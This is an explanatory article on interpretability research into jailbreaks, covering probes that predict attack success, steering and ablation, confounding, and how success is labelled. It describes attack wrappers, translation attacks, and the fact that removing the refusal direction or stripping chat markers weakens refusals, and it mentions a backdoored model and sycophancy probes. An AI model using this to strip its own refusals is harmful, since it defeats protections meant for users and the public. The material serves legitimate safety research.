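# Internal signals that predict jailbreak success and internal signals that cause it

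## Jailbreaks, probes and interventions

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a story, some translate it into a language that is rare in the model's training data, and some come from an automatic search for text that weakens the refusal. Most of these methods work only part of the time. Researchers with access to the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt can often use them to predict, before the reply begins, whether an attempt will work. Finding out whether the same numbers help cause the jailbreak to succeed is a separate, harder problem.

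### From prompt to reply

A chat model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software around the model adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

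Each layer does two things. Its attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector for the last token can take up content from earlier ones. Its other part, a small neural network known as an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

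$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, one per token, and each of these vectors is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

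The model computes the prompt's hidden states before it generates the first token of the reply, which makes it possible to predict in advance whether a jailbreak will succeed. Each layer adds to a running total, so a change that an experimenter makes at one layer carries forward into the later ones.

### Why the same attack works here and fails there

A judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person, labels each response to a jailbreak attempt as harmful compliance or not. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge labels as successes. Many papers instead count requests, and score a request as a success if the judge labels at least one of several responses as harmful compliance.

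Requests differ in how firmly a model refuses them to begin with. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attack methods on 50 harmful requests against three small open-weight models. One of the three, Vicuna-7B, complied with 24% of the requests when they came with no attack at all, so on those an attack had little to overcome. The target model matters as well. A method that tries five persuasive rewordings of each request succeeded on 22% of the requests with Llama 2, 36% with Qwen3 and 100% with Vicuna, under the same judge. (The judge was the same model that wrote the rewordings, so the levels deserve some suspicion, but that would not easily explain such a gap between targets.)

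Jailbreak success also depends on random sampling. Llama 2 complied with none of the 50 plain requests when it answered each once. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each, with unchanged wording and ordinary settings, the judge found at least one success for half of the requests, though their own informal reading put the figure nearer 42%. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries. This randomness limits how well a prompt's hidden states can predict success. For each request, those states were identical across samples, up to numerical noise, so no measurement of them could have separated the answers that succeeded from those that failed.

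The choice of judge can change the result more than any of this. Translation attacks had a 96.0% success rate across the three models when the judge only checked that the answers contained no stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model scored the answers for substance. For reasons like this, *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) ties every success label to a particular target model and judge rather than treating success as a property of the prompt.

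### Reading a signal

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label. To build one for jailbreaks, a researcher runs many attempts, saves a hidden state from each (usually the one at the prompt's last token) and attaches the judge's verdict. The plainest probe is logistic regression:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ has one weight for each number in the hidden state $h$, and $b$ is an offset. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $\hat{p}$ is high on successes and low on failures. If $w \cdot h + b = 1.4$, the estimated success probability is 0.80, and if the sum is zero, it is 0.5. The hidden states that score exactly 0.5 form a flat plane perpendicular to $w$, so the probe is linear. An experimenter can later push the hidden state along $w$. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can have a curved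 boundary. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), the best-known study of this sort, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the outcomes of 35 attack methods.

The usual grade for a probe is the AUROC. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) defines it directly as the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, with ties counting half. In the present setting the positives are successful attacks. Take five attempts:

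| Attempt | Judge's label | Probe score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | success | 0.9 |
| B | success | 0.6 |
| C | success | 0.4 |
| D | failure | 0.6 |
| E | failure | 0.2 |

Three successes and two failures make six success-failure pairs. A outscores both failures, for 2 points. B ties with D and outscores E, for 1.5 points. C scores below D but above E, for 1 point. The total is 4.5 out of 6, so the AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

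With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies A, B and E correctly, so its accuracy on the same five attempts is 60%. A rule that calls every attempt a success would also be 60% accurate. AUROC needs no cut-off and is not raised by guessing the more common label, but it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores would leave it at 0.75, so a high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of success.

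### Changing a signal

An intervention alters the model's internal computation and leaves the prompt alone. Three kinds recur in this literature.

In activation patching, the experimenter replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another and lets the model finish the run. If activations from a failed jailbreak turn a successful one into a refusal, they carry information that affects whether the model refuses.

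Ablation removes a component, feature or direction from the computation, for example by setting a component's output to zero or to its average. To remove a direction $w$, the experimenter subtracts from each hidden state $h$ its projection onto $w$: $\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$.

Steering adds a chosen vector to hidden states during generation, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector $v$ can be the weights of a linear probe or the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of prompts. Researchers use the second method to obtain the refusal direction. Removing this direction makes a model stop refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse.

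### Three claims about one signal

If a probe separates successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.9, that result supports the claim that the signal it reads predicts success. It doesn't establish that the signal controls success, or that a search or training process could change how often attacks succeed by altering the signal.

To show that an internal signal predicts jailbreak success, a probe has to score well on attempts it did not train on, preferably with new requests and new attack methods. It should also beat simple predictors such as prompt length or the name of the attack method. Barez and colleagues also recommend training the same probe on random labels. If it can fit those, its score on the real labels may be due to its own capacity.

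Showing that a signal causes jailbreak success requires an intervention. The experimenter sets the signal to a new value, holds the request, the attack and the model fixed, generates responses and sends them to the judge. The natural control is a change of the same size in a random direction, because any large enough change can disrupt the model. The responses must also stay coherent, because a model that produces gibberish is neither complying nor refusing. Removing the signal tests whether success depends on it, and adding it to failed attempts tests whether it is enough to produce success. Barez and colleagues point out that when behaviour survives the removal of some information, another copy or pathway may have preserved it, so a null result does not rule out a causal role for the signal.

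Showing that a signal works as an optimisation target requires optimising it. A prompt search or a round of training pushes the signal up or down, and the judge then grades the resulting responses. A change in the signal itself is not evidence that it works, because the process was designed to produce that change. The grades should be compared with those from the same process, run on the same budget but optimising a different quantity.

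A signal can predict jailbreak success without causing it because hidden states contain information that later layers never use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split hidden states into features and separated those that only the probe relied on from those that the model's output also relied on. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, while ablating the shared features flipped the model's output far more often. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result with probes for general concepts. Restricting a probe to directions that strongly affect later computation largely preserved its ability to detect the concept and made it substantially better for steering. Two probes can therefore detect about equally well but differ widely in how much control they give. *Representation Without Control* (2026) accordingly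 treats reading plus steering as a stricter test than either alone.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares clean and attacked versions of 30 prompts and measures how far the attack reroutes computation inside the model. Rerouting was the only one of four measures that correlated with jailbreak success (r = 0.461, p = 0.010). The researchers then ablated features in the successful attacks, but none of the four attempts restored refusal. The measure therefore tracked success without leading them to features they could remove to prevent it. Both results are weak evidence. Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, and correcting for testing four measures raises the p-value to 0.04. The failed ablations could mean that the features were irrelevant or, in the paper's view, that other features compensated for their removal.

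Even a signal that controls the model's behaviour under steering can fail as a target for optimisation. Steering writes directly into the hidden state, whereas a search over prompts can reach only hidden states that some text produces. Training changes the weights, and the model may then produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. A probe is trained on ordinary attempts, so an optimiser can find inputs that raise its score in ways no ordinary attempt did. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that even a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control.

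The evidence required depends on what the signal is for. A researcher who writes that an attack works by suppressing an internal representation is making a causal claim, which implies that restoring the representation would stop the attack. A developer who only wants to detect attacks doesn't need a causal claim. Barez and colleagues describe a simple linear detector that identified the triggered behaviour of a deliberately backdoored model with an AUROC above 99%, though nobody had shown how the behaviour arose. The developer does need evidence that the detector works on attacks it wasn't built or tested on. If the developer then trains the model against the detector's score, the optimisation claim matters too, and the earlier detection results are weak evidence of how that training will turn out.

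Readers are most likely to misinterpret a paper that reports only probe accuracy, because a phrase like "the features behind jailbreak success" can have any of the three meanings. Barez and colleagues consider it a misuse of probing to conclude that a model uses information just because a probe found it. They recommend treating the result as a hypothesis to test with an intervention. Until someone runs that test, probe accuracy supports only a prediction about the models, attacks and judge in the study.

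## Why a signal can predict success without controlling it

Researchers train a probe on attempts that nobody has interfered with, so its accuracy depends on how often attacks succeed when the signal happens to have a given value, written P(success | S = s). A causal claim concerns how often attacks succeed after an experimenter sets the signal to that value, written P(success | do(S = s)), where "do" is standard notation in causal inference for an intervention. The two probabilities can differ greatly, as an invented example shows.

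### Observing a signal and setting it

Suppose that a hidden cause A is present in half of all attempts. It might be a wording that the model fails to recognise as harmful. Attempts succeed 80% of the time with A and 20% of the time without it. One component of the hidden state, S, copies A correctly 95% of the time, but no later layer uses S. In 1,000 attempts the expected counts are:

| | Attempts | Successes |
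| --- | --- | --- |
| A present, S on | 475 | 380 |
| A present, S off | 25 | 20 |
| A absent, S on | 25 | 5 |
| A absent, S off | 475 | 95 |

Attempts succeed 77% of the time when S is on (385 of 500) and 23% of the time when S is off (115 of 500). A probe of S has an AUROC of 0.77, and a perfect probe of A would reach 0.80, so S is close to the best predictor available.

Now an experimenter forces S on in all 1,000 attempts. A is still present in 500 of them, which yield 400 successes, and the other 500 yield 100, so the success rate is 50%. Forcing S off also gives 50%, since nothing that affects the outcome has changed.

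$$P(\text{success}\mid S=\text{on}) = 0.95\times 0.8 + 0.05\times 0.2 = 0.77$$

$$P(\text{success}\mid do(S=\text{on})) = 0.5\times 0.8 + 0.5\times 0.2 = 0.50$$

Both lines use the same two success rates and differ only in the weights. A is present in 95% of attempts where S happens to be on, but when someone switches S on, A is present as often as in attempts generally.

A researcher who knew about A could find this out without intervening, because the success rate is 80% with A and 20% without it, whether S is on or off. In practice nobody has a complete list of the hidden causes, which is why researchers intervene.

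Real signals may well fall between the extremes. Suppose later layers use S a little, so that switching it on adds five percentage points to the success rate, with or without A. If the average success rates stay at 80% with A and 20% without it, the observed rates become about 77.5% with S on and 22.5% with S off, a gap of 55 points. When an experimenter sets S directly, the rates are 52.5% and 47.5%, a gap of 5 points. A probe would pick up the 55-point gap from a handful of attempts, but an experimenter would need roughly 1,600 independent attempts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap. A steering experiment on a few dozen prompts can therefore miss a real effect, and its null result is weak evidence that the signal does nothing.

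### Where the gap comes from

In the example, A is a common cause of the signal and the outcome. For jailbreaks, the likely common causes are the request and the attack method, because both shift the success rate and a hidden state computed from the prompt is likely to carry traces of both. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how well such traces predict the outcome in a related problem. They gave models contradictory instructions, one in the system prompt (the text a developer puts before the conversation) and one from the user, and trained probes to predict which the model would follow. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 0.97. A classifier with no access to hidden states reached 0.80 using the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions and which of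 them was in the system prompt. A probe could therefore achieve most of this accuracy by recognising the kind of prompt. The remaining 17 points could come from a causal signal or from a common cause that the researchers didn't record.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran into the same problem with question difficulty when predicting whether a model would solve logic puzzles correctly. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is unusual in that it runs its layers four times for each token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. But on a second set of 1,164 harder questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question, such as its length and the depth of the proof, reached 0.681, about the same as the 0.683 from hidden states. Combining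 everything gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for that gain just included zero.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty fixed. The probe still scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, so its scores did not depend on difficulty alone. But this comparison does not control for causes that differ between two answers to the same question. Among all 237 such pairs, the probe correctly ranked 76% of those in which the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, and 52% of the rest, which is close to chance. Kirin suggests that the model may reach some wrong answers too quickly, in which case the probe could be detecting that.

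A signal can also predict success because it records an outcome that earlier computation has settled. Kirin's older tests gave the probe all the text before the line where the model states its final answer. A later audit found that 56% of 1,557 answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so in many cases the probe may have been checking an answer already in the text rather than forecasting success.

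Jailbreak probes that read the last token of the prompt avoid this version of the problem, because no reply exists yet. The same thing could still happen between layers. If layer 12 determines whether the model will refuse, layer 20 may hold a copy that plays no part in producing the reply, and overwriting the copy would change nothing. But if layer 12 affects the reply through that copy, the copy is causal, so a signal's late position alone doesn't show whether it is causal. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found layer differences consistent with an inactive copy. For two of their three behaviours, they placed the detector at layer 19 or 20 of 32, where it separated examples best, while the interventions with the largest effect were in layers 6 to 10.

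Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, separated the two kinds of signal in models that write out a chain of thought before answering. After each sentence of reasoning, they sampled ten continuations and counted how many ended in a given behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request. Linear probes trained on those counts predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes trained only on finished answers did much worse when applied to the reasoning, though the difference shrank as the reasoning neared its end. Steering vectors are often built from completed refusals and compliances, so they may encode what a text already contains more than what the model is about to do.

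Finally, later layers may barely respond to the direction that a probe reads. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* calculates how much a small step in any direction changes the model's scores for the next tokens. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the median effective number of directions with a substantial influence was between 23 and 47, about 1% of the dimensions of the hidden state. A classifier can use all of the several thousand dimensions. Steps along probe directions did change the output more than random steps, by 37.6% at the median, but steps along the difference between class averages changed it 26.4% more than steps along probe directions. The sensitive directions also varied with context, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. Removing a direction can therefore have no effect even when the model has no redundant copy of the information.

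### Why classifier weights are a poor guide to the signal

A signal may affect the outcome while the weights of the best probe for it point somewhere else. The reason is that a classifier also has to deal with variation that has nothing to do with the label. The standard formula for the best linear classifier, Fisher's discriminant, is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average hidden states of successes and failures. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each component varies within the two groups and which components vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on noisy components and uses correlated ones to subtract the noise they share. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) notes that logistic regression has the same ideal direction when both groups follow bell curves with equal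 covariance, although a probe with fewer training examples than dimensions can learn a different one.

Take a hidden state with two components, $h_1 = s + n$ and $h_2 = n$. The signal $s$ is +1 in successes and −1 in failures. The noise $n$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 and has no relation to the outcome. Alone, $h_1$ separates successes from failures with an AUROC of about 0.76, and $h_2$ is at chance. But $h_1 - h_2$ equals $s$ exactly and separates them perfectly. The best weights are therefore (1, −1), which gives a component with no signal in it as much weight as the component that carries the signal. The difference between the class averages is (2, 0). (Strictly, $\Sigma$ has no inverse here because the noise in the two components is identical. A tiny amount of independent noise in each fixes that and hardly moves the weights.)

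Someone who took the weights at face value would conclude that low values of $h_2$ contribute to success, and they don't. Sadeghi and Becker take the remedy from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues on brain imaging, where researchers had been interpreting classifier weights in the same way. It multiplies the weights by the covariance of all the hidden states, successes and failures together, to recover the pattern that the signal leaves in the data. In the example this gives

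$$\begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

which puts nothing on $h_2$. For Fisher's discriminant the recovered pattern always points along the difference between the class averages, usually called the mean difference.

The distinction matters when an experimenter adds these vectors to hidden states. A failed attempt has the hidden state $(-1+n,\ n)$. Adding (2, 0) turns it into $(1+n,\ n)$, the state of a success with the same noise. Adding (1, −1) turns it into $(n,\ n-1)$, the state of a success whose noise is lower by one. A perfect probe gives both results the same score. But $n$ is noise only in the sense that it is unrelated to the label. Later layers may use it for something else, such as the topic or tone of the reply, and adding (1, −1) would then disturb that too.

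None of this guarantees that the mean difference steers better. That depends on what the later layers compute from the two components. The table shows how far a step of length one moves three possible quantities:

| Later layers use | Step along (1, −1) | Step along (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $h_1$ | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| $h_1 + h_2$ | 0 | 1.00 |
| $h_1 - h_2$ | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The probe's direction has the stronger effect if later layers cancel the noise the way the classifier does, but it has no effect if they add the components. Finding out which case applies requires measurements on actual models.

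### What happens when researchers test both uses

The most systematic comparison is by Sadeghi and Becker, who built a series of directions ranging from a close variant of Fisher's discriminant to the plain mean difference. They tested each direction as both a probe and a steering vector for truthfulness and for positive or negative sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. To make the comparison fair, they set the steering strength for each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

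The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, and their directions were well towards the discriminant end. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best probe's direction was. When the researchers repeated the comparison across ten layers, the same ordering held in 59 of 60 cases. For truthfulness, at equal side effects, the best probe's direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

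For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two beat both. Much of its advantage disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched, so the advantage may have come from the choice of texts. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards responding that they didn't know an answer, which is closer to refusal than either of the other concepts. In Qwen and Gemma, the probe-like direction worked about as well as the mean difference. In Llama, it turned 32% of uncertain wrong answers into abstentions, compared with 44% for the mean difference.

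They also transferred directions between models using a linear map fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. The maps may account for part of that loss, but a probe that works on a second model is still not good evidence that an intervention will work there.

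*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* addresses the same problem by changing how the probe is trained. For each of 50 concepts, the researchers restricted the probe to the 128 directions to which the model's output was most sensitive. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Steering scores, which a language model assigned based on both concept and fluency, improved by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma, and often roughly matched those of the mean difference. The ordinary probes had apparently put much of their weight on directions that added a few points of accuracy but gave little control.

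The contrast is sharper in the work on conflicting instructions. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only about 10% of conflicts, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried to raise that rate by steering. They used four of their conflicts, with 768 responses per setting. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes, a mean difference corrected by the inverse covariance, raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 15.6% but also produced refusals and repetitive text. Steering with the average of four logistic-regression probes, each trained on a single conflict, raised compliance to 53.0%.

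The successful direction there was built from probes, so the result isn't a general argument against using them. It shows that ranking directions by how well they separate outcomes can pick a nearly useless one. Incoherent output was also a problem, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues counted only coherent responses in the figures above. In one setting, 27.6% of responses appeared to follow the system prompt, but 98.3% of all responses were repetition loops. The study steered one model on four conflicts, all about format or wording, and steering had no effect in two of the eight arrangements tested.

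Kirin's steering experiments on Ouro-RLTT were less successful than any of these. They tested seven ways of choosing a direction, including a probe's weights, the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, the gradient of a probe's score and three small trained modules. None consistently changed how often the model answered correctly. The module trained by reinforcement learning increased its reward during training, but accuracy on 12 new tasks was 47.9%, against 45.8% with a random push of the same size and 43.8% with no steering.

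These null results are weak evidence. Most of the tests used between 6 and 12 tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect, and the interventions were tiny. The directions also came from earlier probes, not the one that reached 0.758. Kirin also considered whether the interventions might have been unable to reach the directions that matter for success, and found no support for this geometric explanation, but the sample had only 8 correct continuations out of 344. So the cause of the failure is unknown. Another probe on the same model was useful without steering. When the model could decline the 30% of questions that looked least promising, using hidden states to help choose them gave 92.6% accuracy on the rest, compared with 88.4% using surface features such as length and confidence.

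### Results that go the other way

Bajwa and Poesio tested whether logistic regression detects best and the mean difference steers best in Llama-3.1-8B. On new kinds of data, this held for deception and for recognising high-stakes conversations, where a model's advice could have serious consequences. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's false claim. A mean-difference probe detected sycophancy best, with an AUROC of 0.879, and a form of logistic regression that learns which tokens to attend to steered best.

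The reversal may reflect the data more than the methods. Sycophantic and honest replies in this dataset differed almost entirely in their last few words. The best detector read only the last token, but the mean-difference vector used for steering averaged over the whole reply, which diluted the contrast. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they never steered with the best detector's direction, so they lack the comparison needed to establish a reversal.

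Their main measure of steering also differs from jailbreak success. They altered the hidden states of a transcript and asked the model whether the behaviour was present, yes or no. When the model wrote its own replies under steering on the new data, a separate judge's scores changed little for most directions and strengths. The big exception was the mean difference for sycophancy at a moderate strength, which raised the judge's score from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10. However, the model's yes-or-no answer moved in the wrong direction, and coherence fell to 4.2 out of 10. A jailbreak study would have to rely on the judge's scores of the model's replies.

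Kortukov and colleagues pose the more serious challenge, because they used probes that predict future behaviour to control it. Their method generates several candidates for the next sentence, scores each with the probe and keeps the one with the highest or lowest score. On a benchmark of harmful requests, selecting for low predicted compliance reduced the compliance rate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 70.2% to 29.0%, and no response broke the required format. Across six behaviours in that model, the method was about as strong as adding a mean-difference vector, and it made the text less natural, as measured by perplexity, in 1 of 12 scenarios, compared with 9 for the vector. On two of the other three models, the vector was often stronger where it worked, though in gpt-oss-20b it broke nearly every response for three of the six behaviours.

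This method does use a probe to control behaviour, but it never sets the internal signal. It chooses among texts that the model produced normally, which works even if the signal has no causal effect. In the invented example, suppose someone draws two attempts and keeps one with S on whenever there is one. At least one of the two has S on 75% of the time, so the success rate is 0.75 × 0.77 + 0.25 × 0.23, or about 64%. With five attempts, the success rate rises to about 75%, whereas setting S by hand would leave it at 50%.

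Selection succeeds because the attempts it picks also have A present. It cannot raise the success rate above 77%, the rate among ordinary attempts with S on. It also relies on S continuing to track A, and searching for inputs that turn S on may break that link.

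## Choosing what the signal is meant to predict

The examples so far treated each attempt as either a success or a failure. In published studies, the label on an attempt can mean that the request is harmful, that the prompt contains an attack, that the model refused, or that the model gave a harmful answer. Only the last of these is jailbreak success, so a probe trained on any of the others may predict its own label very accurately but provide little information about which attacks work.

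### Four labels for one attempt

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) uses the example of a request for an advertisement that persuades children to eat laundry detergent. The table shows five invented attempts based on that request and a harmless variant of it.

| Attempt | Harmful request | Attack present | Refusal | Harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
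| Asked plainly; the model declines | yes | no | yes | no |
| Asked plainly; the model writes the advertisement | yes | no | no | yes |
| Asked inside a story; the model writes the advertisement | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Asked inside a story; the model describes an advertising agency and never writes the advertisement | yes | yes | no | no |
| Harmless variant inside the same story, urging parents to lock detergent away; the model declines | no | yes | yes | no |

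No two columns are identical or exact opposites. The fourth row matters most in practice, because many studies count every reply that isn't a refusal as a success. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models sort the same 900 replies to jailbreak attempts into refusals, evasions, harmful compliance and gibberish. One of them, Claude Opus 5, classified 58.7% of the replies as something other than refusals but only 22.0% as harmful compliance, so counting every non-refusal as a success would have more than doubled the success rate.

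The label "harmful request" can also be wrong. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) inspected a published set of 160 requests labelled harmful and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. A model that answers a harmless question like this has not been jailbroken in any useful sense. They also judged that answering the ten requests in the set's political category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, possibly in seven and clearly not in two.

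Ordinary training data makes harmfulness and refusal hard to separate. If the model refuses every harmful request in a dataset and answers every harmless one, the two labels are identical, so a probe's accuracy can't show which one it has learned. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. In three small open-weight models, they compared the hidden states for these requests with the average hidden states for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones.

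Zhao and colleagues found that the way a model's internal states grouped depended on which token they examined. At the last token of the user's request, accepted harmful requests resembled refused harmful ones, so the states grouped mainly by harmfulness. At the last of the markers that follow the request, accepted harmful requests resembled accepted harmless ones, so the states grouped mainly by refusal (in Llama 2, only in later layers). Removing those markers cut Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, which fits the idea that much of the refusal signal forms there. Two probes trained a few tokens apart may therefore detect different things, one harmfulness and the other refusal. But the study counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as acceptance, so its refusal clusters do not separate harmful answers from evasive ones.

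### Success depends on more than the prompt

Chouldechova and colleagues write the outcome of an attempt as a function of the prompt, the target model, its settings and the judge:

$$Y = J\big(L(P;\phi);\,P\big)$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $L$ is the target model, and $\phi$ stands for the settings it runs under, including the decoding rule that picks each token of the reply. The judge $J$ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

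The decoding rule can change a prompt's label even when the average success rate barely changes. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. With sampling, a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts on two Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings, with 49 replies per prompt and setting. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries.

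"At least one success" is a poor label for a probe when each prompt is tried many times. A prompt that succeeds 2% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 tries, and a prompt that succeeds half the time is practically certain to have one. The two prompts would often get the same label, even though the share of sampled replies that succeed is very different.

Which attack prompts succeed also depends on the target model, though comparing single replies exaggerates how much. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* compared Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 100 attack prompts. With one greedy reply per prompt, the outcome differed between models on 64% of prompts, but the researchers estimate that random sampling alone would produce about 85% of that disagreement. Sampling five replies per prompt gave clearer evidence that the models differ. They disagreed on whether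 any of the five replies succeeded for 81% of prompts, compared with the 29% expected if the choice of model made no difference.

### A harmfulness score that ranked successes below failures

The main experiment in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* tests how well a score for harmful requests predicts harmful answers. The score comes from Llama 3.1 8B's attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. The researchers inserted three learned vectors into the system prompt and measured how much the final position drew on them in 20 of the model's attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer. They then trained a classifier built from decision trees on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful requests to turn these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. On new requests from the same source, the score separated harmful from safe with an AUROC of 0.985.

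The inserted vectors let the researchers measure at a fixed position. Without them, an attack wrapper, the text placed around a request to get it past the model's refusal, changes both what a detector reads and where it reads. The researchers used the vectors only for scoring and generated every reply from the unmodified prompt.

They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals and wrote each as a plain request and with one of five kinds of wrapper, balanced across the two groups. If $\mu_{hw}$ is the average score when harmfulness is $h$ and wrapping is $w$ (1 for present, 0 for absent), the effects are:

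$$\tau_H = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{10}-\mu_{00})+(\mu_{11}-\mu_{01})\big]$$

$$\tau_W = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{01}-\mu_{00})+(\mu_{11}-\mu_{10})\big]$$

$$\tau_{HW} = (\mu_{11}-\mu_{10})-(\mu_{01}-\mu_{00})$$

Harmfulness raised the score by 0.521 on average ($\tau_H$), and wrapping lowered it by 0.094 ($\tau_W$). The interaction, $\tau_{HW}$, was −0.257 (95% confidence interval −0.359 to −0.158). These figures imply that wrapping lowered the score of a harmful request by about 0.22 and raised that of a harmless one by about 0.03. With wrapping, the detector's AUROC for harmful intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803, while the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer rose from 0.05 to 0.27, as judged by Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

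Of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, 27 succeeded and 73 failed, which makes 1,971 success-failure pairs. The harmfulness score had an AUROC of 0.220 on these pairs (interval 0.109 to 0.343), meaning that the successful attack had the lower score in nearly four out of five pairs.

An AUROC of 0.220 is as predictive as one of 0.780, because reversing the order of the scores turns one into the other. Here, a low harmfulness score predicted success among harmful requests. A filter could not simply block low scores, because most harmless requests also score low. Nobody intervened on the score, so the result doesn't show that lowering it makes an attack succeed.

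The model may refuse what it recognises as harmful, so attacks succeed when it recognises the harm only weakly. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* cites earlier work by Ball and colleagues in which effective jailbreaks suppressed internal harmfulness features. But milder requests might also score lower and be refused less often, whatever the wrapper does. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Even among plain requests, those that succeeded tended to score lower (AUROC 0.128), though there were only five of them. Among requests that had failed when plain, the size of the change in score after wrapping barely predicted success (AUROC 0.421). However, a low wrapped score still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the plain request's score and outcome and for the kind of wrapper, so the mildness of the request is unlikely to explain everything.

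The kind of wrapper explains part of the reversal. Only 15.4% of the 1,971 pairs compare two attempts that use the same kind of wrapper. Centring the scores within each kind moved the AUROC to 0.333, which is closer to chance (0.5) but still clearly below it.

The same internal features could predict success much better than the harmfulness score did. A new classifier trained on the outcomes reached an AUROC of 0.930 on goals absent from its training data. The best simple baseline, which used the success rate of each kind of wrapper, scored 0.156 lower. The classifier reached 0.875 on kinds of wrapper it had not trained on and 0.725 on a separate set of 350 jailbreak prompts, where a classifier using only the words reached 0.651. The harmfulness score had failed to predict success because of the label it was trained on.

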